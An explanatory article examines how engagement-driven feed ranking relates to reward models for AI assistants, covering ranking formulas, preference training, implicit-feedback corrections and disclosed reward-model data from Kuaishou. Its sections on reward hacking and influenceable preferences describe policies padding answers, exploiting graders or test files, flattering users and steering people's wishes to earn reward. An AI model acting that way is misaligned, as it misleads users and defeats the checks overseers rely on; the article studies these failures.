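# Reward models from engagement platforms and their influence on AI assistants

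## How feeds learn from behaviour and assistants learn from preferences

A recommender system is software that picks which posts, videos or products a person sees, and in what order. A reward model scores answers to prompts, and chatbot developers use the scores to train a chatbot or to select among its outputs. The two come from separate fields, but some companies now build both. Meta runs Instagram and trains an assistant, Meta AI. Alibaba runs the short-video feed inside its shopping app Taobao and trains the Qwen language models.

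Platforms tune their feeds to keep people active. One worry is that the data, techniques or targets behind these feeds will shape what reward models reward, and that the effect will spread from a company's own chat products to assistants that people use for everything. Whether this happens is an empirical question, but the evidence is hard to understand without knowing something about how each system works.

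### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens Instagram, the software gathers posts from accounts the person follows and from strangers, then narrows the pool in stages. The late stage scores a few hundred candidates per request. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, an account by Meta's own engineers, give the core of the score:

$$s(c) = \sum_j w_j \, p_j(c)$$

Here *c* is a candidate post, *p<sub>j</sub>(c)* is the predicted chance that this viewer will take action *j* (like, save, comment on or share it), and *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight Meta gives that action. A few predictions are quantities rather than probabilities, such as expected seconds of viewing. Large learned models make the predictions, but the sum is ordinary arithmetic, so engineers can add a term and have it running within hours.

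The predictions are based on engagement signals, which are records of user behaviour such as clicks, likes and return visits. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes the same approach in LinkedIn's feed. Each past showing of a post is a training example, labelled by whether the member then lingered on it beyond a set time, liked it, commented on it or shared it.

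A small example, with invented weights and probabilities, shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report to the moderators −100.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Political argument | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.35 |
| Personal insult | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.10 + 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.10 |

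The feed ranks the argument first, the photo second and the insult last. If the weight of a reply drops from 10 to 2, with the same posts and the same viewer, the scores become 0.12 for the photo, 0.03 for the argument and −0.30 for the insult, so the photo moves to the top.

Platforms seldom publish their real weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes Twitter's code release as the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula. The company, now X, still publishes code. X (2026) lists fifteen predicted actions for its For You feed, including blocking, muting and reporting, which carry negative weights. According to Social Media Today, the weights in the code are 0.5 for a like, about 1 for a repost, about 5 for a reply, about 20 for a copied link and −234 for a report, which means that one expected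 report cancels out 468 expected likes.

Instagram chooses the weights with an automated search that tries settings on live users and adjusts them toward a few headline metrics. Engagement therefore enters twice, in the predictions of single actions and in the metrics the company uses to judge the whole feed. Chen and colleagues name sessions and daily active users as Meta's core measures of visiting and retention (the share of users who come back within a set period). Taobao has built some longer-term measures into the ranking model itself. *A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes targets that count how much a person goes on to watch after a given video, and how much of the same creator's work that person watches over seven days.

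An engagement objective is a goal defined by this sort of behaviour, such as more messages or higher retention. It stands in for something harder to observe. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) notes that recommenders have no clear test of user satisfaction, which shows up only in delayed, noisy and sparse signals over days or weeks.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Chatbot developers face a version of the same difficulty, since nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. They usually collect human judgements and fit a formula to them. Lambert's (2025) textbook on this method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. Labs now combine this with training on tasks where a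 program can check the result, such as mathematics. They still rely mainly on preferences where quality depends on tone, clarity or judgement.

Assistants learn from preference pairs, which consist of two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course that accompanies the book, gives the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer says that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other says it has to do with light and the atmosphere "and stuff". A rater picks the first.

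Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The preferred answer only has to be better than the other, and both may be wrong. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, professional workforces produce most of the data for the popular models, on contracts that can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Chat products also gather preferences from ordinary users by showing two answers side by side or putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply.

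To turn choices into scores, most reward models use a formula that dates from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength. If *r* is the logarithm of the strength, this becomes

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \text{sigmoid}\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

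Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that raters will choose A 82% of the time. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference between them. A single score therefore has no meaning without another to compare it to.

Training compares that prediction with the rater's actual choice. The loss, the number that training reduces, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. The loss is 0.20 if the rater chose A and 1.70 if the rater chose B, and the larger loss produces a larger correction. The reward model is usually itself a language model, with one extra layer that outputs a single number for the prompt and answer.

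### How the score trains the chatbot

The chatbot under training is the policy, as distinct from the reward model that scores it. In each round the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely next time. Left alone, this can carry the policy a long way from sensible text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and the policy maximizes

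$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \times D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy π has drifted from the reference model π<sub>ref</sub>, a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. In practice, software samples an answer from the policy and calculates how much more probable that answer is under the policy than under the reference model. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes drift.

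In *Lecture 10*, Lambert derives the best possible policy under this penalty. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by *e* to the power of *r*/β, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose there are only two possible answers, a plain one that the reference model gives 90% of the time and a flashy one that it gives 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 1 and 2. The ideal policy gives the flashy answer 23% of the time at β = 1 and 86% of the time at β = 0.25. The scores are the same in both cases, but the lower β weakens the penalty, so they affect the policy more.

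The penalty exists because a reward model is only an approximation, and a poor one for text unlike anything its raters saw. Policies that drift into such text repeat themselves, switch languages mid-answer or produce strings of odd characters. Several 2026 recipes for reasoning and tool use, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, leave the penalty out. Lambert links the penalty's shrinking role to the spread of rewards from automatic checks, which are much harder to game than a learned reward model. Most training against human preferences still includes it.

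### What the two systems share, and where they part

Feeds and assistants learn in similar ways. Both use records of how people reacted to fit a model that predicts reactions to something new, then optimize for the predicted reaction instead of the actual one.

A feed chooses among existing items. If its model overrates angry posts, those posts rise, but the ranker cannot make any of them angrier. A chatbot is trained to write new text that scores well, so training can keep pushing its writing further toward whatever the reward model overrates. People who post on feeds also adapt to the ranking. Social Media Today, for example, concluded from X's weights that the best way to reach more people is to write posts that others will re-share. But those writers have to read the code, or guess at it, and then change their habits, whereas reinforcement learning makes the adjustment automatically at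 every update.

The contrast is one of degree, because developers can also use a reward model only to choose among answers. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes several answers and the software keeps the one with the highest score, which is close to what Instagram does with its few hundred posts. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* that best-of-N sampling keeps the output much closer to the reference model than reinforcement learning does.

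A feed predicts what one particular viewer will do, whereas the standard reward model takes only the prompt and the answer as input, so its score reflects something like the average rater's preference. Raters also give their feedback in response to a question, while a feed relies mostly on implicit feedback, which is behaviour that the software logs in passing, such as copying, skipping or continuing.

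That last distinction is becoming less clear. Chatbot users also regenerate answers, close the tab or write back angrily, and Lambert suggests that such behaviour could bring rewards closer to what users want. He also warns that a more specific reward gives the policy more to exploit. Behavioural records also have statistical problems, above all selection bias, where some answers are more likely to draw feedback than others of equal quality.

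### Reward hacking and sycophancy

Reward hacking means raising the reward score without making the answer better. A policy commonly does this by writing long, confident answers that help no more than short ones. More crudely, it can repeat rare words that raise the score because of an accident in the reward model's training. On agent tasks, where a program grades the work, it may learn to exploit the grader or the test files instead of doing the task.

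The general principle is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Reward hacking differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward may score well on new prompts too, because the fault is in the reward model that produces the score. Typically the true quality of the answers improves with the score for a while, then declines as the score keeps rising.

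Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. An assistant can learn it from preference data when raters give more credit for being supportive and confident than for being right. This can happen without any error by the reward model, because if people do pick the flattering answer, a model that scores flattery highly has predicted them correctly. The mistake is assuming that the answer people chose was better for them, and predicting their choices more accurately would not fix it.

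Who rates the answers also matters. Lambert relays a question from the researcher John Schulman about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers, since people may reward agreement with their own views. A developer who hires raters can assign the two jobs to different people, but feedback from inside a chat product nearly always comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

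### Three routes from the feed to the assistant

Influence could travel as data, as methods or as goals, and each would leave different traces.

The most direct route is through data, when platform records become training data for a reward model. A developer might take two replies to one forum question and mark the one with more votes as better. A company's disclosure that its training set includes such records proves that the reward model was exposed to them, but they may not have changed it. If two reward models differed only in whether their training data included the platform records, and they scored the same answers differently, that would be evidence of an effect. The evidence would be stronger if two policies, one trained against each reward model, gave answers that differed in the same direction as the scores.

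A team can use a platform's recommender techniques without using any of its data. It might predict several user reactions to a chatbot's answer, weight them, add them up and tune the weights on live traffic, just as for a feed. Design documents can show that a team did this. To show that the technique itself changed what the chatbot says, someone would have to replace it with another while holding the data and the target fixed. The change could be for better or worse. Instagram's engineers separate a viewer's general habit of liking things from the appeal of a particular post, and the same correction might make thumbs-up data from generous users more accurate. Feeds also borrow from language models. X ranks its feed with a network that it adapted from Grok-1, a language model from xAI. The use of the same techniques is therefore weak evidence that a feed and an assistant were built with the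 same aims.

A company takes the goal route when it trains a policy to produce longer chats or more return visits, or when it runs an A/B test (an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares their behaviour) and ships whichever version brings more people back. Neither method needs platform records or recommender techniques. Choosing versions by return visits can favour engaging behaviour even if paid experts supplied every preference pair. Training objectives and launch criteria would show whether a company took this route. To find out whether it changed the answers, someone has to compare versions that differ in their objective and measure accuracy or flattery as well as return visits. One signal can also serve two routes. Heart reactions, which Meta has used in training its assistant, are records of behaviour, and they also become a target once the policy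 is trained to attract more of them.

A sycophantic assistant from a social media company does not, by itself, support any of the three. Paid raters also tend to favour long, confident and agreeable answers, so the same behaviour could arise in a laboratory that has never run a feed. Even a proven effect in one product would not show that the same happens in others. To show that the influence carries over, a study has to test a general-purpose reward model, one meant to judge many kinds of answers, or an assistant trained with it, on prompts unlike those that produced the engagement data.

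## Theory: what clicks, copies and likes reveal about what users want

A reward model is supposed to predict which answers people like. Chatbot logs don't record that, but they do record which answers people copied. Someone can read a good answer, act on it and close the window without copying it. To train on this kind of implicit feedback, a developer needs an account of how liking an answer leads to copying it.

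Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, put theirs in a single equation. Six of them work for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network also known as RedNote, and the others are at universities in China and Singapore. They presented the work at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Their method, ImplicitRM, treats a copy as the product of two hidden facts:

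$$Y = Y^* \times T$$

The left side is 1 if the user copied the answer. On the right, the starred term is 1 if the user liked it, and *T* is 1 if the user was disposed to act. A copy appears in the log only if both are 1, which gives four groups of answers:

| Group | Liked? | Disposed to act? | Copied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative-active | No | Yes | No |
| Positive-passive | Yes | No | No |
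| Negative-passive | No | No | No |

The last three groups look the same in the log, so developers can't be sure that users disliked any given answer. This problem is known as missing negatives. The data also has selection bias, because people copy some kinds of answer far more readily than others. Clicks are biased in the same way, and the survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) gives the example of search advertisements, where whether someone clicks depends partly on the ad's position on the page.

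Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 factual answers and 1,000 conversational ones, and users like 60% of each. They copy half of the factual answers they like but only 5% of the conversational ones. The log then contains 300 copied factual answers and 30 copied conversational ones. If a developer counts every uncopied answer as disliked, the reward model will learn to predict approval rates of 30% and 3%, even though users liked both kinds equally.

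This does more harm on some prompts than on others. A policy's answers compete with other answers to the same prompt, so a low score for conversation in general matters little. But many prompts allow either a conversational answer or one that is easy to copy. Someone who describes a quarrel with a friend could get a few questions about what happened, or a numbered plan that is easy to paste elsewhere. Training on the naive scores would push the policy toward the plan.

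### A correction from recommender research

If the developer knew the two copying rates, they could easily correct the counts. Each copied factual answer would count as 1/0.5 = 2 liked answers and each copied conversational answer as 1/0.05 = 20, so both totals would be 600. This correction is called inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the chance that a liked answer is copied. Statisticians developed it for surveys and medical data. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied it to recommender systems, where people mostly watch and rate the films they like.

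They also measured how wrong estimates from uncorrected data can be. They took a table of film ratings in which they knew every entry, hid about 95% of it in a pattern that mimicked real rating habits, and compared two flawed sets of predictions. The first set predicted five stars for some one-star ratings, and the second did so for some four-star ratings. The true average errors were 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Estimates from the visible ratings alone were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse set look more accurate. With weighting, the estimates matched the true errors.

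The method works only if every rating has some chance of appearing and the propensities are right. If the developer in the copying example assumed a conversational rate of 10% instead of 5%, the estimate would drop from 600 liked answers to 300. Doubly robust estimation, a related technique, adds a model that predicts the missing ratings. Its result is right on average if either the propensities or the predicted ratings are right.

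Copy logs are harder to correct than film ratings, which include one-star ratings, because nobody copies an answer to record that it was bad. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) gives a version of the correction for such data, in which each positive example also cancels some of the apparent negatives. In the example, each of the 30 copied conversational answers stands for 19 others that users liked but did not copy. Subtracting these 570 answers (30 × 19) from the 970 uncopied ones leaves the 400 that users really disliked. The developer still needs to know the propensity to make this correction.

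### Estimating liking and acting together

ImplicitRM tries to learn the propensities from the log itself. Two small networks sit on top of a frozen language model. One estimates *y*, the chance that a user likes the answer, and the other estimates *t*, the chance that the user is disposed to act. If the user copied the answer, it belongs to the positive-active group. If not, the software divides it among the other three groups according to their probabilities. Leaving out a small constant that keeps the arithmetic stable, the chance that the user liked an uncopied answer is

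$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{y\,(1-t)}{1-y\,t}$$

The numerator is the chance of liking without acting, and the denominator is the chance that no copy appears. For *y* = 0.6 and *t* = 0.05 the result is 0.57/0.97, or about 0.59. Training then counts an uncopied conversational answer as 59% liked and 41% disliked, where the naive method would count it as wholly disliked. The loss for the liking network is

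$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big[\, g_i \log y_i + (1-g_i)\log(1-y_i) \Big]$$

where *g* is 1 for a copied answer and the probability above for an uncopied one. A matching loss trains the other network. At each step the software recalculates the group probabilities, holds them fixed and updates both networks. Bekker and colleagues had used the same formula in a similar alternating procedure.

### What the unbiasedness theorem establishes

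Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss a developer would calculate from users' true likes and dislikes. The proof assumes that the group probabilities are correct, but the software derives them from its own estimates of liking and acting. If the estimates of liking were already correct, training would be unnecessary.

The 30 copied conversational answers show why this matters. Several explanations fit them equally well:

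| Guess: share liked | Guess: share of those copied | Copies expected per 1,000 | Share liked after one more round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 30 | 60% |
| 6% | 50% | 30 | 6% |
| 3% | 100% | 30 | 3% |

Each guess comes back unchanged, so training can get stuck on a wrong one. A developer who assumed that people copy conversational answers as readily as factual ones would get the second row, which repeats the tenfold error. The formulas are also symmetrical. Swapping the two networks would not change the combined loss, so a developer cannot tell from the copies alone which network has learned liking and which has learned acting.

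Bekker and colleagues had described the general difficulty. If any item can have any propensity, there is no way to tell whether an item went unlabelled because its propensity was low or because it was probably negative. They let the propensity depend on fewer features than the classifier uses, but even then they need a further assumption, such as that some recognizable kind of item is always positive. If users liked every answer that fixed a software bug, say, the copying rate among those answers would reveal the propensity. ImplicitRM gives both networks the same representation of the prompt and answer. The networks cannot set their estimates for each answer independently, which may rule out some wrong explanations, but the theorem does not show that it rules out all of them.

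The derivation also assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, liking and acting are independent. That is doubtful, since people who are delighted with an answer are probably more likely to do something with it. In *CausalRM* (2026), several of the same researchers assume that users give feedback mainly on answers they feel strongly about. ImplicitRM also treats every copy as a sign of approval. Wang and colleagues mention misclicks as an exception for later work, but people also copy answers to mock them or to check them elsewhere.

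### What the experiments tested

The experiments used simulated feedback, not logs from Xiaohongshu or any other platform. Wang and colleagues took three public datasets with explicit ratings, HelpSteer (helpfulness scores), UltraFeedback (scores given by GPT-4) and PKU-SafeRLHF (grades for severity of harm). They split each set of scores at the median into liked and disliked, hid some of the likes, and trained reward models on what remained. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that a model's predictions explain.

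| Dataset | Uncopied counts as disliked | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM did best on all three datasets, but existing methods had already achieved most of the improvement over the naive approach. A competing method, SelectMix, had a lower average absolute error than ImplicitRM on two of the three.

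The simulation also left out the harder problem, which is that users may copy some kinds of liked answers more often than others. It hid likes at random, so every liked answer in a dataset had the same chance of producing a copy, as if users in the earlier example copied the factual and conversational answers they liked at the same rate. The simulated users were less likely to act on answers they disliked, but those answers never produce a copy anyway. The results are therefore good evidence that the method copes with missing negatives, but weak evidence that it copes with uneven copying. Meta found uneven feedback in live data from its AI characters.

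Wang and colleagues also trained two Qwen chatbots against reward models built from PKU-SafeRLHF. On HarmBench, a set of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, the Qwen2.5 model responded safely 84% of the time after training with the naive reward model and 93% with ImplicitRM. On a similar test, WildGuardMix, the figures were 77% and 88%. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged the answers and counted refusals as safe.

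These gains depend on what the simulated users liked. Their preferences were based on the datasets' safety labels, so they approved of safe answers. A real person who asks how to hide malware from antivirus software is more likely to copy the instructions than a refusal. A reward model trained on those copies would favor the instructions, and a perfect correction for selection bias would only make it reflect that preference more accurately.

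Of the three routes, this work mainly provides evidence about methods. Wang and colleagues credit the four groups to a 2024 paper on recommender systems and adapt one of its theorems. Several methods in their comparison also come from recommender research, including doubly robust estimators that advertisers use to predict purchases after a click. Recommender techniques have clearly reached reward modelling at a company that runs a feed. But here they remove a distortion from behavioural data, which is not evidence of an engagement objective. Wang and colleagues do not report using ImplicitRM in a deployed assistant.

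### When people choose what they do not want

Even if the correction worked perfectly and a reward model predicted exactly which answers each user liked, what people like in the moment can differ from what they would want on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study this gap in a mathematical model of a feed. They assume a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only their behaviour.

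Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a considered side. The considered side decides whether to open the app. After each item, there is a probability *p* that impulse carries the user straight on to the next one, and otherwise the considered side decides whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* moreishness and compare it to the pull of the next potato chip. The considered side gets an average value *v* from each item while its interest lasts, and after each item there is a probability *q* that the interest continues. Each item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The expected session length *T* (no longer the disposition to act) and the expected benefit *S* are

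$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the time when the user wants to be there. The second covers the overrun, when only impulse keeps the session going. If *S* would be negative, the user never opens the app. With *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, raising the moreishness has this effect:

| Moreishness *p* | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
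|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

If a platform moved down the table, sessions would triple in length, and then the user would stop visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the longest sessions give the user no benefit. Yet long sessions can also be good for people. With no moreishness and *q* = 5/6, the same user would stay just as long, for six items on average, but get a benefit of 12 instead of zero.

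Engagement can therefore be a good guide or a bad one, depending on the content. Kleinberg and colleagues show that it works well if no item is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable. If *p* never exceeds α, and every item's value lies within β of some typical value *v*<sub>0</sub>, then choosing content for engagement costs the user at most

$$2\beta\, T_{\text{best}} + \frac{\alpha\,(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha}$$

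where *T*<sub>best</sub> is the session length under the content that is best for the user. For α = 0.05, β = 0.1, a typical value of 3 and a best session of two items, the loss is at most 0.56, which is small next to the benefit of 4 in the top row of the table.

They also prove that the most engaging content can be worse for the user than the best content available in only two ways. It is either more moreish, or it holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a series of instructional videos where one short one would have been enough. An assistant could do the latter by spreading one answer over several turns, even if the user were not impulsive.

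It is less clear whether moreishness carries over to chatbots. In an extension of the model, having to choose the next item interrupts the impulse, and a chatbot user normally has to type the next message. But previews of the available items can restart the impulse, and an assistant that ends each reply with a tempting suggestion might do the same.

In the model, return visits are a better measure of a user's benefit than minutes per session, because the considered side decides whether to open the app. If sessions grow longer while fewer people visit, the content is probably moreish. When *p* is greater than *q*, users get less out of longer sessions once sessions pass a certain length. A platform could detect this by surveying people afterwards about how they felt about the time they spent.

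All this assumes that users can accurately predict how much they will value a visit. The model also leaves out habit, which Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge may play a major part in overuse and which would weaken the case for relying on return visits. Finally, the model treats the considered side's wishes as the person's real ones, a value judgement that many people who regret an evening of scrolling would share.

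### When the system changes what people want

The users in that model keep the same wishes throughout. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes users whose wishes can change, including under the AI system's influence. It builds on the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step and collects a reward at each step. In the paper's version, the reward depends on the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can alter.

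Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories and would score a recommendation of one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen has a total of −100 after the first recommendation, 0 after the second and +100 after the third. If it plans three or more steps ahead, its best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks maximize roughly this sum, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time. Correcting for selection bias would not help, since Bob does like the recommendations once he is a believer.

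A general theorem covers a simplified setting with two possible reward functions, no randomness and no way back once the person has changed. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward by influencing the person than it ever could without doing so, then every optimal policy influences the person, provided the horizon is long enough. Influence here only means that someone's wishes develop differently from how they would have without the system, so a good teacher has influence too. The theorem shows that the incentive exists, but not that the influence is harmful or that a chatbot would learn to exert it during training. Experiments on manipulation are needed to test what a chatbot would learn.

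Shortening the horizon does not reliably solve the problem. Clickbait raises engagement immediately but erodes trust later, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead will favor it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Ordinary preference training also has this problem. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so an answer can win by changing their minds through flattery, an authoritative tone or omitted information. Carroll and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may arise in this way. A rater's score for a single reply gives a policy no credit for effects that take weeks to appear, but an engagement target such as monthly retention can. Using retention to choose between finished versions can also reward these effects, even if the company trained each version one reply at a time. This argument concerns the goal route.

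Judging everything by the wishes a person had at the start is an imperfect remedy, because it can reinforce unhealthy ones. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of Charlie, a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each one either permits influence that people might object to or is too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. The examples are small and invented, and the designer in them knows exactly how the person's wishes would change. Carroll and colleagues conclude only that a straightforward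 solution "may not exist". They also note that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look welcome, so we cannot tell from the mathematics alone which changes are legitimate.

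## Disclosed training data: what platform companies' general reward models reward

Companies seldom publish the data behind the models that score their assistants' answers, but two short-video companies, Kuaishou and ByteDance, have published much of it. Kuaishou runs the Chinese app of the same name, and ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. Staff at both have worked with university researchers on general-purpose reward models and have listed the preference pairs they used. These lists are mainly relevant to the data route, because any likes, watch time or return visits that went into the pairs should appear in them.

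Other internet companies build reward models too, so Kuaishou and ByteDance may not be typical. For instance, staff at Xiaohongshu helped build ImplicitRM, and *You Only Judge Once* (2026) cites Skywork-VL Reward, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Kunlun.

### R1-Reward

*R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that judges answers to questions about images. Its sixteen authors come from Kuaishou, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tsinghua University and Nanjing University. A standard reward model gives each answer a number. R1-Reward instead takes a question with two answers, writes a comparison and ends with "1" or "2", with no option for a tie.

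The training set has about 200,000 preference pairs, all from public datasets. Human annotators labelled the 105,740 pairs from MM-RLHF. The other 100,000 are a sample from four more datasets, not all of which people labelled. In RLAIF-V, for example, AI models chose the better answer. WildVision-Battle contains votes by visitors to a public website, who chose between two chatbots' answers. These votes are the closest thing in the set to feedback from ordinary users, but they are not implicit feedback, because visitors gave them on request.

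Training had two stages. First, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged every pair and wrote out its reasons, with up to three attempts to reach the same choice as the label. The base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, learned to imitate these comparisons. The second stage was reinforcement learning on the harder pairs, which GPT-4o had needed at least two attempts to get right or had never got right. The model now wrote its own comparisons and earned

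$$\text{result} \times (1 + 0.5 \times \text{consistency}) + 0.5 \times \text{format}$$

Suppose each term is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The result term depends on whether the model's choice matches the label. The consistency term depends on whether the written comparison supports that choice, which a second Qwen model checks. A correct choice scores 2 if the reasons match it and 1.5 if they contradict it. A wrong choice scores at most 0.5, however coherent the reasons for it. Zhang and colleagues added the consistency term because their model sometimes gave reasons for preferring the second answer and then chose the first.

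R1-Reward rewards whatever the labellers of its source datasets preferred, without a fixed list of qualities to look for. It first learned how to justify a choice from GPT-4o, an American competitor's model. On this evidence, GPT-4o influenced R1-Reward's reasoning more than Kuaishou's users did.

### The reward model behind Keye-VL 1.5

Kuaishou has also built a reward model for its own assistant model, Keye-VL, which answers questions about text, images and video. According to the *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), the reward model started as a copy of Keye-VL-preview, the previous version of the assistant. Like R1-Reward, it compares two answers to the same question. It can do this directly or after assessing each answer on nine dimensions. The report names four of them: credibility, correctness, redundancy and relevance.

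The training went as follows:

1. The model learned from three sets of pairs: the R1-Reward data, a large public dataset called MMPR, and answers from Keye-VL-preview that people had labelled by hand.
2. Kuaishou then trained it on pairs in which the better answer was the shorter one, to counter a preference for long answers.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model compared wrong answers from Keye-VL-preview with right answers from larger models, and saw more pairs from MMPR. Kuaishou removed pairs whose answers differed greatly in length. The model earned its reward for choosing correctly and for using the required format.

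The second step addresses a common cause of padded answers. If the better answer in most training pairs is also the longer one, a reward model can do well by measuring length. Including pairs in which the shorter answer is better makes length a less reliable signal. The correction also discourages taking longer than necessary to answer, which an engagement objective might encourage. Kuaishou gives no figures for how much of the length bias it removed.

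In the third step, "better" often just means correct, so much of the documented data teaches the model to recognize errors, and only part concerns taste.

In the last stage of Keye-VL 1.5's training, Kuaishou uses the reward model to score tasks with no reference answer, where taste matters most. Simple rules check the format of answers, and another AI model compares an answer with the reference when rules cannot easily check the match. For open-ended questions, Kuaishou says it aims to improve the "reliability, interactivity, and style" of the replies. It does not define interactivity, which could mean asking a useful question before answering or keeping the conversation going for its own sake. Interactivity is the closest thing in the recipe to an engagement objective, but Kuaishou does not tie it to any measure of behaviour, such as the number of messages.

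Kuaishou also had three annotators score the finished assistant's answers to 200 questions about videos on a scale from 1 to 5. The new version scored 0.57 points higher than Keye-VL-preview for correctness and 0.25 higher for completeness, but 0.24 lower for fluency and 0.26 lower for creativity. One would expect roughly the opposite from training an assistant to charm people. However, the ratings can't isolate the reward model's effect, because Kuaishou had also changed most of the other training.

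### The base model and the test that asks about likes

A reward model can inherit something from the model it started as, even if no engagement signal went into its preference pairs. Keye-VL-preview learned from Kuaishou's own videos. Kuaishou's *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes more than 600 billion tokens (fragments of text, images or video) of training data from public and in-house sources. In some exercises, the model had to put shuffled frames back in order or find the video that best matched a group of others. The platform data used here records what is in the videos, not how people reacted to them.

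Reactions do appear in KC-MMBench, a test of 1,840 questions in six tasks that Kuaishou built from material on its app. In one task, High Like, the model is given a video's cover and some information about its content and has to predict whether the video can get a high rate of likes on the platform. Kuaishou determined the right answers by counting the likes each video received within a set time after upload and dividing the videos at a threshold.

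The table shows Keye-VL's accuracy when it reasons before answering, alongside the best score among three similar-sized rival models from Alibaba, Xiaomi and the InternVL project.

| Task | Keye-VL | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Will this video get a high rate of likes? | 55.3% | 51.1% |
| Do these videos cover the same event? | 54.3% | 52.3% |
| What order do these videos belong in? | 84.4% | 78.7% |
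| Is this comment pornographic? | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| Do these pictures show the same product? | 87.1% | 81.9% |
| What are this product's attributes? | 55.1% | 20.1% |

Random guessing would get half of the High Like questions right. If the six tasks are of equal size, this one has about 300 questions, so chance alone could move a score by five or six points in either direction. Keye-VL may therefore have little or no ability to predict likes. Its lead over the best rival is 4 points, compared with 35 for product attributes, where Kuaishou's e-commerce data probably helped. Heavy training on like counts should have produced a larger lead, unless likes are hard to predict without information about the viewer, which a feed has but this test does not provide.

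Even so, Kuaishou may have trained Keye-VL-preview on likes. The first Keye report describes reinforcement learning on short-video tasks, using "ground-truth or annotated labels" to match the company's "desired value orientations". Kuaishou does not name the tasks, and the labels could have come from moderation decisions or like counts. If Kuaishou used like counts, they helped shape Keye-VL-preview, which was the starting point for the reward model.

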